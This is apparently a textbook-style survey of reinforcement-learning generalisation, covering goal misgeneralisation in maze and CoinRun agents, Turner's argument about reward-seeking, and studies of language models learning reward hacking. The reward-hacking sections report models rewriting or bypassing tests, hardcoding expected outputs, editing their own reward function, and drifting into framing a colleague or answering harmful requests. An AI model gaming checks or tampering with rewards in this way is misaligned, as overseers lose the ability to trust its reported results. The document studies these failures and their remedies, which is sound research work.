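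Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a maze game as a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. The mouse later ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, so going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. The mouse kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

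The policy and the critic can learn different wrong cues from the same training. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. To find out what the policy was pursuing, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the policy had learned to go right. A tester who checks only the critic could therefore mispredict what the agent will do.

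Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer cues that are simpler than the intended one or that come up more often than the reward. They illustrate the second case with a maze of keys and chests, where only opening a chest earns reward and each chest uses up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, and occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

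### What makes it a wrong goal

This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Shah and colleagues' definition requires the agent to still have the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little extra tuning would make it succeed. The agent's behaviour there must also be inconsistent with the intended goal but consistent with another goal that fitted its behaviour in training. The definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal.

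A navigation task illustrates how learning the wrong cue differs from an ordinary breakdown. In a three-dimensional world, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and can see the rewards it has received. During training, a partner that visits the spheres in the right order is sometimes present, and the agent learns to follow it.

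When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it round the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It scored far worse than a random policy, which an agent that merely gets stuck would not do. The agent could see the penalties, but the partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent presumably had little reason to learn to stop following when penalised.

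The sphere-visiting agent scored terribly on a reward function that was correct throughout, whereas an agent that exploits a faulty reward function scores highly on it.

### Which of several cues an agent learns

The examples show that an agent may learn the wrong cue, but not how to predict which cue it will learn. Brown and Young (2026) studied this systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents had to reach an object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. The object's colour and shape never varied within a stage of training, so the agent could use either as a cue.

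Brown and Young used PPO to train one agent on each of 12 possible targets (three colours times four shapes) for three million steps. They then trained separate copies of each agent for another three million steps on each of 8 targets, leaving out the blue ones because the network would respond to them much as it would to red ones. This gave 12 + 96 = 108 agents for the first analysis. They trained another 190 with distractors, objects that gave no reward, for a total of 298.

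For the test, they put two objects into each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added one colour and two shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent for 100 episodes per pair. Agents trained without distractors had never had to choose between two objects.

Their choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess, in which the chance of choosing A over B is

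$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

If object A scores 100 points more than object B, the agent should choose A over B 64% of the time. If B also scores 100 points more than C, the agent should choose A over C 76% of the time. The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairings and used to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairings, so one number per object summarises most of the agent's preferences between objects. But the scores come from the agent's choices in other test mazes, so they don't yet let us predict its preferences from its training.

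Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, but the one trained on a red diamond was an exception and went mainly for red objects.

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It followed colour rather than shape, going for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The networks, colours and shapes all differed between the experiments, and the diamond result suggests that the particular shape matters. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent will go by shape, or by colour, without testing it.

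Agents also kept preferences from earlier targets. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new one. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the agent's preferences considerably when the targets shared a feature, but otherwise had no strong effect.

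### Predicting the cue from the training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model that they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, and simulates how policy gradient training would change them. In its simplest form, each colour and each shape has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. If objects a and b are in the maze, the agent reaches a first with probability

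$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1}$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither. Training on a target raises its value until it reaches a fixed level 1/τ, which changes the feature values w by

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{1/\tau-\varphi\cdot w}{\|\varphi\|^2}\,\varphi$$

Here φ is 1 for the target's colour and shape and 0 for everything else, so ‖φ‖² is 2. The model moves the target's value to 1/τ and splits the change equally between colour and shape.

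Suppose 1/τ is 2 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross raises red to 1 and cross to 1. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red starts at 1. The red cross then already has half the value it needs, so training adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 |
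| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Learning the old feature has partly blocked learning the new one. When the agent in the third row is offered a black cross and a red ring, the model predicts that it will reach the ring 63% of the time and the cross 23%. An agent trained only on the red cross would reach each of them 42% of the time. Psychologists have observed the same effect in animal conditioning, and Brown and Young took inspiration from a model of it. The effect occurs because further training hardly changes a policy that already does the right thing, which is also why repeated rewards had limited effect in the corridor with the lamp.

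In the full model, features can gain value at different rates, and training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another. Brown and Young estimated these effects from the agents' choices. By their estimates, training on a red cross gives about two thirds of the increase in value to the cross shape, whereas training on a red diamond gives slightly more than half to the colour. This agrees with what the two agents did.

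They measured the fit by the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 |
| Only the last training stage counts | 0.204 |
| Both stages count, order ignored | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Best possible with one value per feature for each agent | 0.125 |
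| Best possible with one score per object for each agent | 0.092 |

The last two rows are fitted directly to each agent's choices, so they serve as limits and not as competing predictions. The model uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents together, and its error is almost four fifths of the way from guessing to the lower limit. Its error was nearly as low on agents left out of the fitting (0.153). When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

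Ignoring the order of the stages increased the overall error only slightly. The agents do show blocking, but it explains little of the variation across all of them, and Brown and Young concede that their model may not capture it fully. The agents' whole history matters, because a model based only on the last stage did much worse.

These results come from one type of maze, one network design and one algorithm, with a single training run for each agent. The model also requires a list of the relevant features in advance. That is easy when every object is a colour plus a shape, but nobody has such a list for a robot in a kitchen or a language model. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent's last training task is not enough to predict what it will pursue, especially if it trained on something similar before.

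### What each remedy changes

Varied training data helps because following the wrong cue then earns less reward. Random coin placement had this effect in CoinRun, where the designers had supplied the cue, as did random actions in the Frozen T-Maze, where the agent had created it. Sometimes the training data lacks variety only because episodes are too short. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples, and shields to protect itself from monsters that chased it. Monsters were nearly always present in the 25-step training episodes, so the agent learned to value shields. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after all the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem.

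If levels that separate the cues are extremely rare, training can include more of them by choosing levels with high *regret*, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. Suppose one level in 1,000 has a moved coin. An agent that always runs right has almost no regret in the other 999, but high regret wherever it misses the coin. Choosing levels by regret would therefore show it many more moved coins than random sampling. In principle, a policy that minimises its highest regret over all levels can't ignore the coin if some policy does well everywhere.

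In practice, one rarely knows the best possible return. If the procedure estimates it by the highest return the agent has reached in that level so far, a level where the agent has always missed the coin appears to have no regret, and the method overlooks the failure it should find. The method also cannot select a level that the generator never makes. If the generator always puts the coin on the right, running right and seeking the coin both have zero regret.

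Testing the policy with the cues separated, as described for the sign and the exit, shows which cue to vary in the next round of training, but it doesn't change the policy. A related approach is to let the agent keep learning on altered levels without telling it the reward. An agent called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) did this in *CoinRun* on levels with moved coins and, according to the paper, learned to pursue the coin. This avoids labelling the new situations, but someone must still provide them.

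### Cues that nobody thought of separating

All of these remedies need situations in which the cues lead to different actions, and no training set can contain all of them. Shah and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using the example of an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the Covid pandemic and always booked restaurants because that was what she wanted. "Book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" would have led to the same action throughout its training data. Nobody would have thought of adding a pandemic to that data, and many other features of the world are just as constant during training.

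Training doesn't have to cover every situation. Training with coins in the last fifth of the level was enough to make agents find coins everywhere, and randomising the coin's position in just 2% of levels helped considerably. Randomising ten known features independently breaks all 45 pairwise correlations between them at once. But this helps only with features that somebody has thought of, and a little variety may not be enough, since the mouse still ran to its corner after training with some.

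One could also train several policies that all do well in training and have the system ask a person whenever they choose different actions. In a level with a moved coin, a policy that seeks the coin and one that runs right would soon act differently, so the system would ask for help even if no one had foreseen the problem. But getting both kinds of policy is difficult. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong behaviour in training runs with different random seeds, so ten CoinRun agents might all run past the coin. Shah and colleagues add that a system that acts only when all its policies agree may be too cautious to be useful.

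Shah and colleagues' other reply concerns the most dangerous case, in which a capable system hides the fact that it is pursuing a different goal. Such a system must have some internal representation of what its designers wanted. Researchers might therefore detect the deception by examining the network's internal computations, or by having other models look for flaws in its behaviour, even if they never guessed the cue. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a system could learn to deceive these checks as well. The reply also doesn't address simpler failures, such as an agent that runs past the coin it was meant to collect. That agent isn't hiding anything, and its network may not represent the coin as the intended goal at all.

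## Predicting whether a policy will seek high-reward states it has never reached

In the six-cell maze, the green-seeking policy would have collected the treasure if it had reached N, but it never went there. Whether an agent heads for a new state matters most when a large reward lies off its usual path. The designers may hope the agent finds that reward if it is at the end of a shortcut, but hope it doesn't if the reward is full marks from a scorer that accepts fake answers.

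### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning does not in general produce agents that pursue reward. In a policy gradient method, reward affects the network only through the update, which strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action. In his example, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens computations for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Suppose the robot later works out that pressing the button would produce reward. No reward has strengthened a tendency to act on that fact, so knowing it won't necessarily make the robot press the button. But if the robot pressed the button by accident early in training, the update would make pressing more likely, so Turner would keep the button out of reach at first.

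He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. The definition concerns behaviour, so the network need not represent reward explicitly.

Turner also answers two common objections. The first is that some methods provably converge to the best policy, which would go to any sufficiently large reward, however far away. Turner replies that these proofs assume the agent tries every action in every state, which no agent does in a large environment. The same reasoning would imply that everyone ends up crossing the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. The second objection is that training selects policies that earn high reward, so it must select for pursuing reward. Turner replies that if the agent earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects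 as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

In 2023 he added a note that the argument concerns model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of its environment.

### A room worth 100

The difference between these methods and others is easiest to see in a corridor.

```
room (+100) --- gold door --- S --- exit (+1)
```

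The agent starts in S. Going left takes it through the door into the room, going right takes it through the exit, and either move ends the episode. During training there was only a wall where the door is now, so the agent's policy gives the exit a score of 9.21 and the door a score of 0. A softmax converts these into probabilities of 99.99% and 0.01%.

If the agent runs 1,000 more episodes, there is a 90% chance that it never opens the door. In that case every return is 1, every advantage is 0, and the policy doesn't change. The expected policy gradient does include the room, because each episode has a 0.01% chance of ending there with an advantage of about 99, but the agent learns only from the episodes it has run.

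Next, the agent trains in a second corridor, where a gold door leads to a reward of 5. If this raises the policy's score for gold doors to 6, the chance of opening the door in the first corridor is now 3.9%. A second agent uses Q-learning on the same experiences and always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Its estimate for the exit is 1, and training in the second corridor raises its estimate for opening any gold door from 0 to 5. A third agent plans using a correct model of where each move leads and what reward it earns.

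The table gives the chance that each agent opens the door on its next visit. In the middle column, the exit is worth 10 instead of 1, and we assume the policy's scores stay the same.

| Agent | Room 100, exit 1 | Room 100, exit 10 | Room −100, exit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, first corridor only | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Policy gradient, both corridors | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Q-learning, first corridor only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
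| Q-learning, both corridors | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Planner with correct rewards | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Changing the room's reward from 100 to −100 affects only the planner, which was told the room's reward. The other agents have the same experiences in both cases, so they behave the same way. This part of Turner's argument also applies to Q-learning, because the reward in an unvisited room has no effect on an agent that learns only from its own experience. The agent's prediction of that reward can still affect what it does. The Q-learning agent opens the door because it predicts a reward of 5, whether the actual reward is 100 or −100. When the exit is worth 10, the same prediction keeps it out of the room even if the room is worth 100.

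### When predicted rewards attract an agent

Turner's critics point out that many reinforcement learning methods do act on predicted rewards. Q-learning will head for the room only if its estimates generalise to an action it has never tried. A mistakenly high estimate would influence its choice just as strongly as a correct one.

A critic can have a similar effect on a policy gradient agent, but only after the agent has taken a step in the right direction. Suppose there is one more cell between S and the gold door, and the agent once steps into it and turns back. If the critic has learned that being next to a gold door has a value of 5, the step into that cell gets an advantage of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 1 = +3.5. The update makes the agent more likely to approach the door, even though the agent has never opened it. This requires the critic's estimate to generalise to the extra cell.

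A planner must correctly predict where its actions lead and what rewards are there, and it must look far enough ahead to find those rewards. It usually has to learn its reward model. After the second corridor, such a model might predict a reward of 5 behind every gold door, and the planner would then make the same choices as the Q-learning agent. Some methods, such as Dreamer, use a learned model to generate imagined episodes and train the policy on them, so an update can strengthen an action that the agent has taken only in imagination. Turner expects the result for model-based methods to depend on how much of the agent's computation goes into searching through possible futures when it acts.

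Some critics also expect training to produce agents that pursue reward itself. They argue that an agent that understands its situation well and does whatever it expects will be rewarded should get at least as much reward as one that simply tries to complete its tasks, so gradient descent should favour it over time.

The size of this effect depends on how often the two behaviours earn different rewards. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 tasks worth one point each, and in 20 of them the scorer rejects every honest attempt but accepts a fake answer. An agent that pursues reward can earn 1,000 points and an honest one 980. Only those 20 tasks favour pursuing reward over honesty, and only if the agent tries a fake answer.

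Turner accepts that training on a wide range of tasks could strengthen the pursuit of reward. If an agent solves mazes and writes sonnets, its maze-solving computations help only in mazes, while computations about what earns reward help with both tasks. But trying to do whatever task it is given also helps with both. For reward-seeking learned this way to lead the agent to a reward it has never reached, the agent must be able to work out what an unfamiliar scorer will accept, and its tendency to act on such conclusions must carry over to the new task.

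### Language models already know about scorers

A maze agent cannot observe the program that computes its reward. But a language model has read about software tests, exams and cheating before reinforcement learning begins, so even in its first training episode it can reason about what the scorer will accept. A reward then strengthens that reasoning. Turner wrote in 2025 that he had not understood this when he made his argument, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts.

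A language model can also improve its strategy without its parameters changing. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini can find ways to game a task by reflecting repeatedly on their earlier attempts within one context.

Training can reinforce a trick only if the model tries it, so knowing about the trick isn't enough. Two experiments support this. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained four openly available models on hard programming problems. The models could fool the tests in three ways, such as ending the program before the tests ran. In one version, the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them in most of the training settings.

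In another version, the models had learned of the tricks only from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents. Both Olmo models started using the tricks during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt also described the tricks, all four models learned to use them. Without the prompt, the GPT-OSS models probably tried the tricks too rarely to learn them, since models trained on the documents hardly ever used the tricks before reinforcement learning unless encouraged. The Olmo models also learned to use the tricks from documents alone only after the researchers increased exploration.

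In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with examples instead of documents. Their models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Each answer was two program files, a solution and a test, so a model could cheat by changing the target or making the test always pass. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

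The researchers then trained the models to imitate 15,599 answers from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these answers (fewer than 200) happened to contain cheating. The models still hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several soon learned to, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on more than 96% of problems. Llama 3.1-8B never learned to cheat, so seeing examples isn't always enough.

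### How far rewarded cheating spreads

In these experiments the models learned to cheat on the kind of task they trained on. Researchers have tested in several ways whether the models will then cheat on a new kind of task, which involves unseen states.

An early study, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo and eight sets of multiple-choice questions on which the highest-scoring answer was not the honest or helpful one. In one set, agreeing with the user's stated opinion earned a high score. In each of 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to each question from four of the sets, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. On the other four sets, it then chose the exploitative answer about 2.6 times as often as before, with increases of 1 to 19 percentage points. The model also wrote more about how its answers would be evaluated, which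 could be why the behaviour carried over.

Khalifa and colleagues took three of the models from the number puzzles and tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. They showed each model up to three of a problem's tests and hid the rest. Another language model counted how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests copied the expected outputs instead of solving the problem.

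| Model | Before any training | After imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

The third model, Qwen3-8B, cheated in 3% of cases after imitation alone and in 17% after reinforcement learning. In the puzzles the models usually replaced the test, while on HumanEval they wrote expected outputs into the solution, so they were not simply repeating a trick. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a general disposition to exploit the scorer. That may be too strong, since both settings involve programs and visible tests, and a habit of doing whatever makes a visible test pass would explain the results equally well.

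Yudelson and Ivanov (*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*) used a more realistic setting, training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of coding environments that allowed cheating. Both models then cheated in held-out environments with a different structure, and sought reward more often than before training. GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

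Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on some of the same environments. They tested it on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution can pass. After training, it cheated on 38% of the short problems, up from 3%. Its cheating rate rose only slightly on repairs to large software projects and on tasks unlike programming, such as writing a thank-you note that a program scores by counting phrases like "grateful". The model already cheated often on the non-programming tasks before training.

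These results suggest that cheating spreads more readily to tasks that resemble the training tasks. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Its rate of harmful answers to new requests in this form rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but barely for requests rewritten as stories or left in their original form. The training also penalised harmful answers to requests that were not rewritten as maths, which may have limited the spread.

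*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a different kind of transfer, in models that learned to find loopholes in regulations. Models trained only on historical regulations found a larger share of the loopholes in invented regulations than models trained directly on the invented ones, by more than 15 percentage points for the best checkpoint. But choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates the result, as it did with the mazes. The result also measures how good a model is at finding loopholes, which isn't the same as how inclined it is to use them.

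### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Researchers disagree about how often learning to cheat on programming tests leads to unrelated harmful behaviour. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which this had happened. They used several tests of misbehaviour to compare their models with others that had the same training but could not use the cheating tricks. Much of the increase over the comparison models came from a test of whether the model would frame a colleague. An Olmo-7B model did so in 65% of trials after one training run that used documents, and in 39% after another run. Averaged over all the tests, the Olmo models trained with documents had misbehaviour scores between 5.7% and 12.8%.

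Even these averages are hard to attribute to cheating alone. Reading the documents had already raised the scores of Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B before reinforcement learning began, and the Olmo-7B comparison model had begun to misbehave slightly more without cheating. Khursheed and colleagues found that severe misbehaviour of this kind stayed near zero after training on hackable coding tasks. Golechha and colleagues suggest that with only three tricks available, their models may have memorised the tricks instead of learning to look for them.

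*Honesty to Subterfuge* provides earlier evidence that cheating can escalate. Language models trained on a series of tasks that could be gamed went on to edit their own reward function. For predicting behaviour, this is the most direct counterpart to the unvisited room, because editing the reward function is a new action that can earn more reward than the usual ones. The result does not show how often other models will do the same.

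None of these tests fully distinguishes a model that pursues reward from one that has learned a collection of tricks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the difference. For example, researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that the scorer prefers short answers, and another to believe that it prefers long ones. If each copy then writes answers of the length it believes the scorer prefers, its behaviour depends on that belief and not only on habits from earlier training. This might not mean that the model pursues reward, because a model whose goal is to help people might also treat the scorer's preferences as evidence of what people want.

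*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is METR's report on OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In METR's view, the agents seemed motivated to understand how the scorer worked.

### What reduced the spread

Khalifa and colleagues got the best results by removing the cheating examples before training. Qwen2.5-7B then hardly ever cheated during reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy. Filtering works here because a model that never tries to cheat is never rewarded for it, just as a policy gradient agent is unaffected by a door it never opens. Filtering offers less protection for models that discover the trick without any examples, as two of the eight models did.

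Another experiment reduced the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Even at 0.25, cheating still got a higher reward than an honest failure, which got 0, but the model cheated much less and kept improving at the puzzles. Larger penalties worked better, and their effect carried over to new tasks. On HumanEval, cheating fell from 38% to as little as 15%, which is still five times the rate before training.

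Penalising cheating requires detecting it. In the number puzzles, a program can do this perfectly by comparing the files with the originals, because an honest answer only fills in the missing expression, while every trick also changes something else, such as the target, the given numbers or the test. Where detection is imperfect, undetected tricks still earn their full reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties with other remedies in a coding environment and in medical conversations where flattery earns part of the reward. With the best remedy, a small Qwen model performed about as well as one trained without any loophole.

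Instructions in the prompt gave mixed results. When Khalifa and colleagues told the model not to alter the tests, it cheated less, but its honest performance also collapsed. *Inoculation prompting* instead tells the model to use the loophole during training, and the researchers remove that instruction afterwards. This is meant to teach the model to cheat only when told to, so that the reinforced behaviour has little overlap with ordinary prompts. The method nearly eliminated cheating in the number puzzles once the instruction was removed, though honest performance dropped early in training and recovered only in part. Golechha and colleagues tested whether it would prevent other kinds of misbehaviour, but their results were unclear.

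Teaching a model rules beforehand did not prevent cheating either. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation. It still learned to cheat on the programming tasks, even when about a quarter of the later training rewarded it for following the principles in conversation. The principles had more effect on tasks less like the ones where cheating was rewarded. On tasks such as the thank-you note, the models trained on principles cheated about half as often as the original model given the same reinforcement learning. But on repairs to large software projects, monitoring programs caught a smaller share of their cheating, apparently because they cheated on tasks where it was harder to spot.

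## Reinforcing language models so that they solve new problems

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Choosing a token appends it to the text, so the next state is certain. When a program computes the reward by checking the final answer or running tests on the code, researchers call the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Some researchers count a whole answer as one action, but training still adjusts the probabilities of its tokens.

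Nearly every state a language model reaches is new to it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token openings, and even on a familiar problem the model will rarely write the same half-finished solution twice. It therefore has to generalise between attempts at the same problem. Solving a new problem requires it to generalise further, comparable to playing a held-out level of a game.

### What pretraining supplies

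In the corridor with the lamp, a person chose the features that let one reward affect several states. A language model learns its features in *pretraining*, by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. Detecting that a result contradicts an earlier line, for example, helps it predict how a worked solution continues. Such contradictions can occur in a geometry proof, a tax return or a faulty program. If the network uses some of the same features in all three, the gradients for these texts overlap before any reinforcement. Rewarding the model for rechecking a geometry result can then make it more likely to recheck the program too.

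Pretraining also ensures that a language model writes some correct solutions for training to reinforce. A model that picked tokens at random would almost never write one. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that pretraining limits what the model tries. Answers unlike anything it learned in pretraining are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so reinforcement mainly strengthens kinds of answer that the model already gave. Agents that learn Go or Atari games often start from scratch, so they have no such prior to limit what they try.

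### Reinforcement compared with imitation

*Supervised fine-tuning* is behavioural cloning for language models. It trains the model to reproduce, token by token, example answers usually written by a person or another model. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared it with reinforcement on two tasks whose rules were changed after training.

In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression worth 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task based on real streets, the model gave compass directions in training but had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Two other tests kept the rules but changed the images. The card game used red suits instead of black ones, and the navigation task used routes in cities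 around the world instead of New York.

Both methods continued from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, and used equal computation.

| Change in the test | Start | After reinforcement | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
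| New direction words, streets as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| New direction words, streets as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The rows for new direction words give the share of correct steps, which is an easier measure to score well on than the share of completed routes. If errors were independent, a model that got 91.8% of steps correct would complete a ten-step route 43% of the time. The figures for new cities are consistent with a test of only 18 routes, so the estimate of the large improvement there may be imprecise.

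Reinforcement raised performance under the new card values by only three or four points, and most of the difference between reinforcement and fine-tuning comes from the drop after fine-tuning. The gain also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. Performance under the new values rose by 6.0 points when the model had up to ten attempts per problem in training, but by only 0.5 when it had a single attempt.

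Reinforcement did not work without imitation either. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, the model wrote long, rambling answers, the checker could not extract anything to reward, and every run failed. When they started from a model with too much fine-tuning, reinforcement could not restore its performance under the new rules.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that the drop after fine-tuning occurred because models kept following the instructions they were trained on. They repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When new instructions asked for 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of "up", "down", "left" and "right", the fine-tuned models kept using the old words. Lin and colleagues then built a test that displayed the new instructions but scored answers by the old ones. In Sokoban,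 the models did about as well on this test as on the training task.

So the models had learned to solve the puzzle, but they ignored the instructions because these had never changed in training, much as the agent in the Frozen T-Maze stopped using a signal it no longer needed. The remedy was to replace the four direction words with random words in every example and explain the new words in the prompt. The models then coped much better with instructions they hadn't seen.

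For harder puzzles, such as two boxes on a 10 × 10 grid after training with one box on a 6 × 6 grid, the examples also had to include written reasoning. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement on these tasks. But the reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained by reinforcement on the same tasks.

The amount of data also affects how well fine-tuning generalises. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement uses eight attempts at every problem, whereas fine-tuning usually uses one correct answer. With about 15,000 such answers, the fine-tuned models did roughly as well as the reinforced one in maths but worse elsewhere. With 39,000, the number of correct answers that reinforcement had produced, the gap nearly closed. Adding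 98,000 wrong answers closed it completely, perhaps because many of them contained correct steps. The best mixture, which beat reinforcement, took 90% of its answers from the reinforced model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

Hou and colleagues think the larger sets help because they contain more of the rarely used solution methods. They used another language model to identify 138 methods in the answers. Models trained on larger sets used the rare methods more often on non-maths questions and solved more questions with them.

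They also analysed a simplified network in which every question contains several cues, each of which leads to a correct answer. Pretraining has already linked cues to answers, so further training only changes which cues the network attends to. If nearly all the example answers use one cue, fine-tuning teaches the network to look for that cue. Reinforcement rewards every correct answer equally, so the network learns to attend to all the cues. When a new question contains only a rare cue, the reinforced network almost always answers correctly, but the fine-tuned one does so with probability at most ½.

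But in the analysis, the simplified network is trained on the exact average reward over all possible answers. Reinforcement lacks this advantage in practice, because it can strengthen a rare method only after the model has tried it.

Both experiments are evidence against the idea that imitation can only memorise. Imitation can generalise as well as reinforcement if the model learns from many varied answers, including answers close to what it would write itself. But both experiments still depended on reinforcement, which had produced the reasoning examples in one and most of the best mixture in the other.

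### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or make it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To distinguish the two, researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over problems. If c of n recorded attempts at a problem were correct, the estimate for that problem is

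$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. If two of ten attempts are correct, pass@5 is 78%.

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement) solves each problem in a set 5% of the time. After training, it solves each of 70% of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@64 |
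|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 42% | 70% |

With one attempt, the trained model is far better. From 24 attempts onwards, the base model solves more of the problems. (These numbers are invented.)

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in several families of models, on maths, programming and questions about images. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B during training with GRPO, a version of PPO that uses group averages instead of a critic. They trained on some problems from Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested on others. MATH500 is a different and easier set.

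| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

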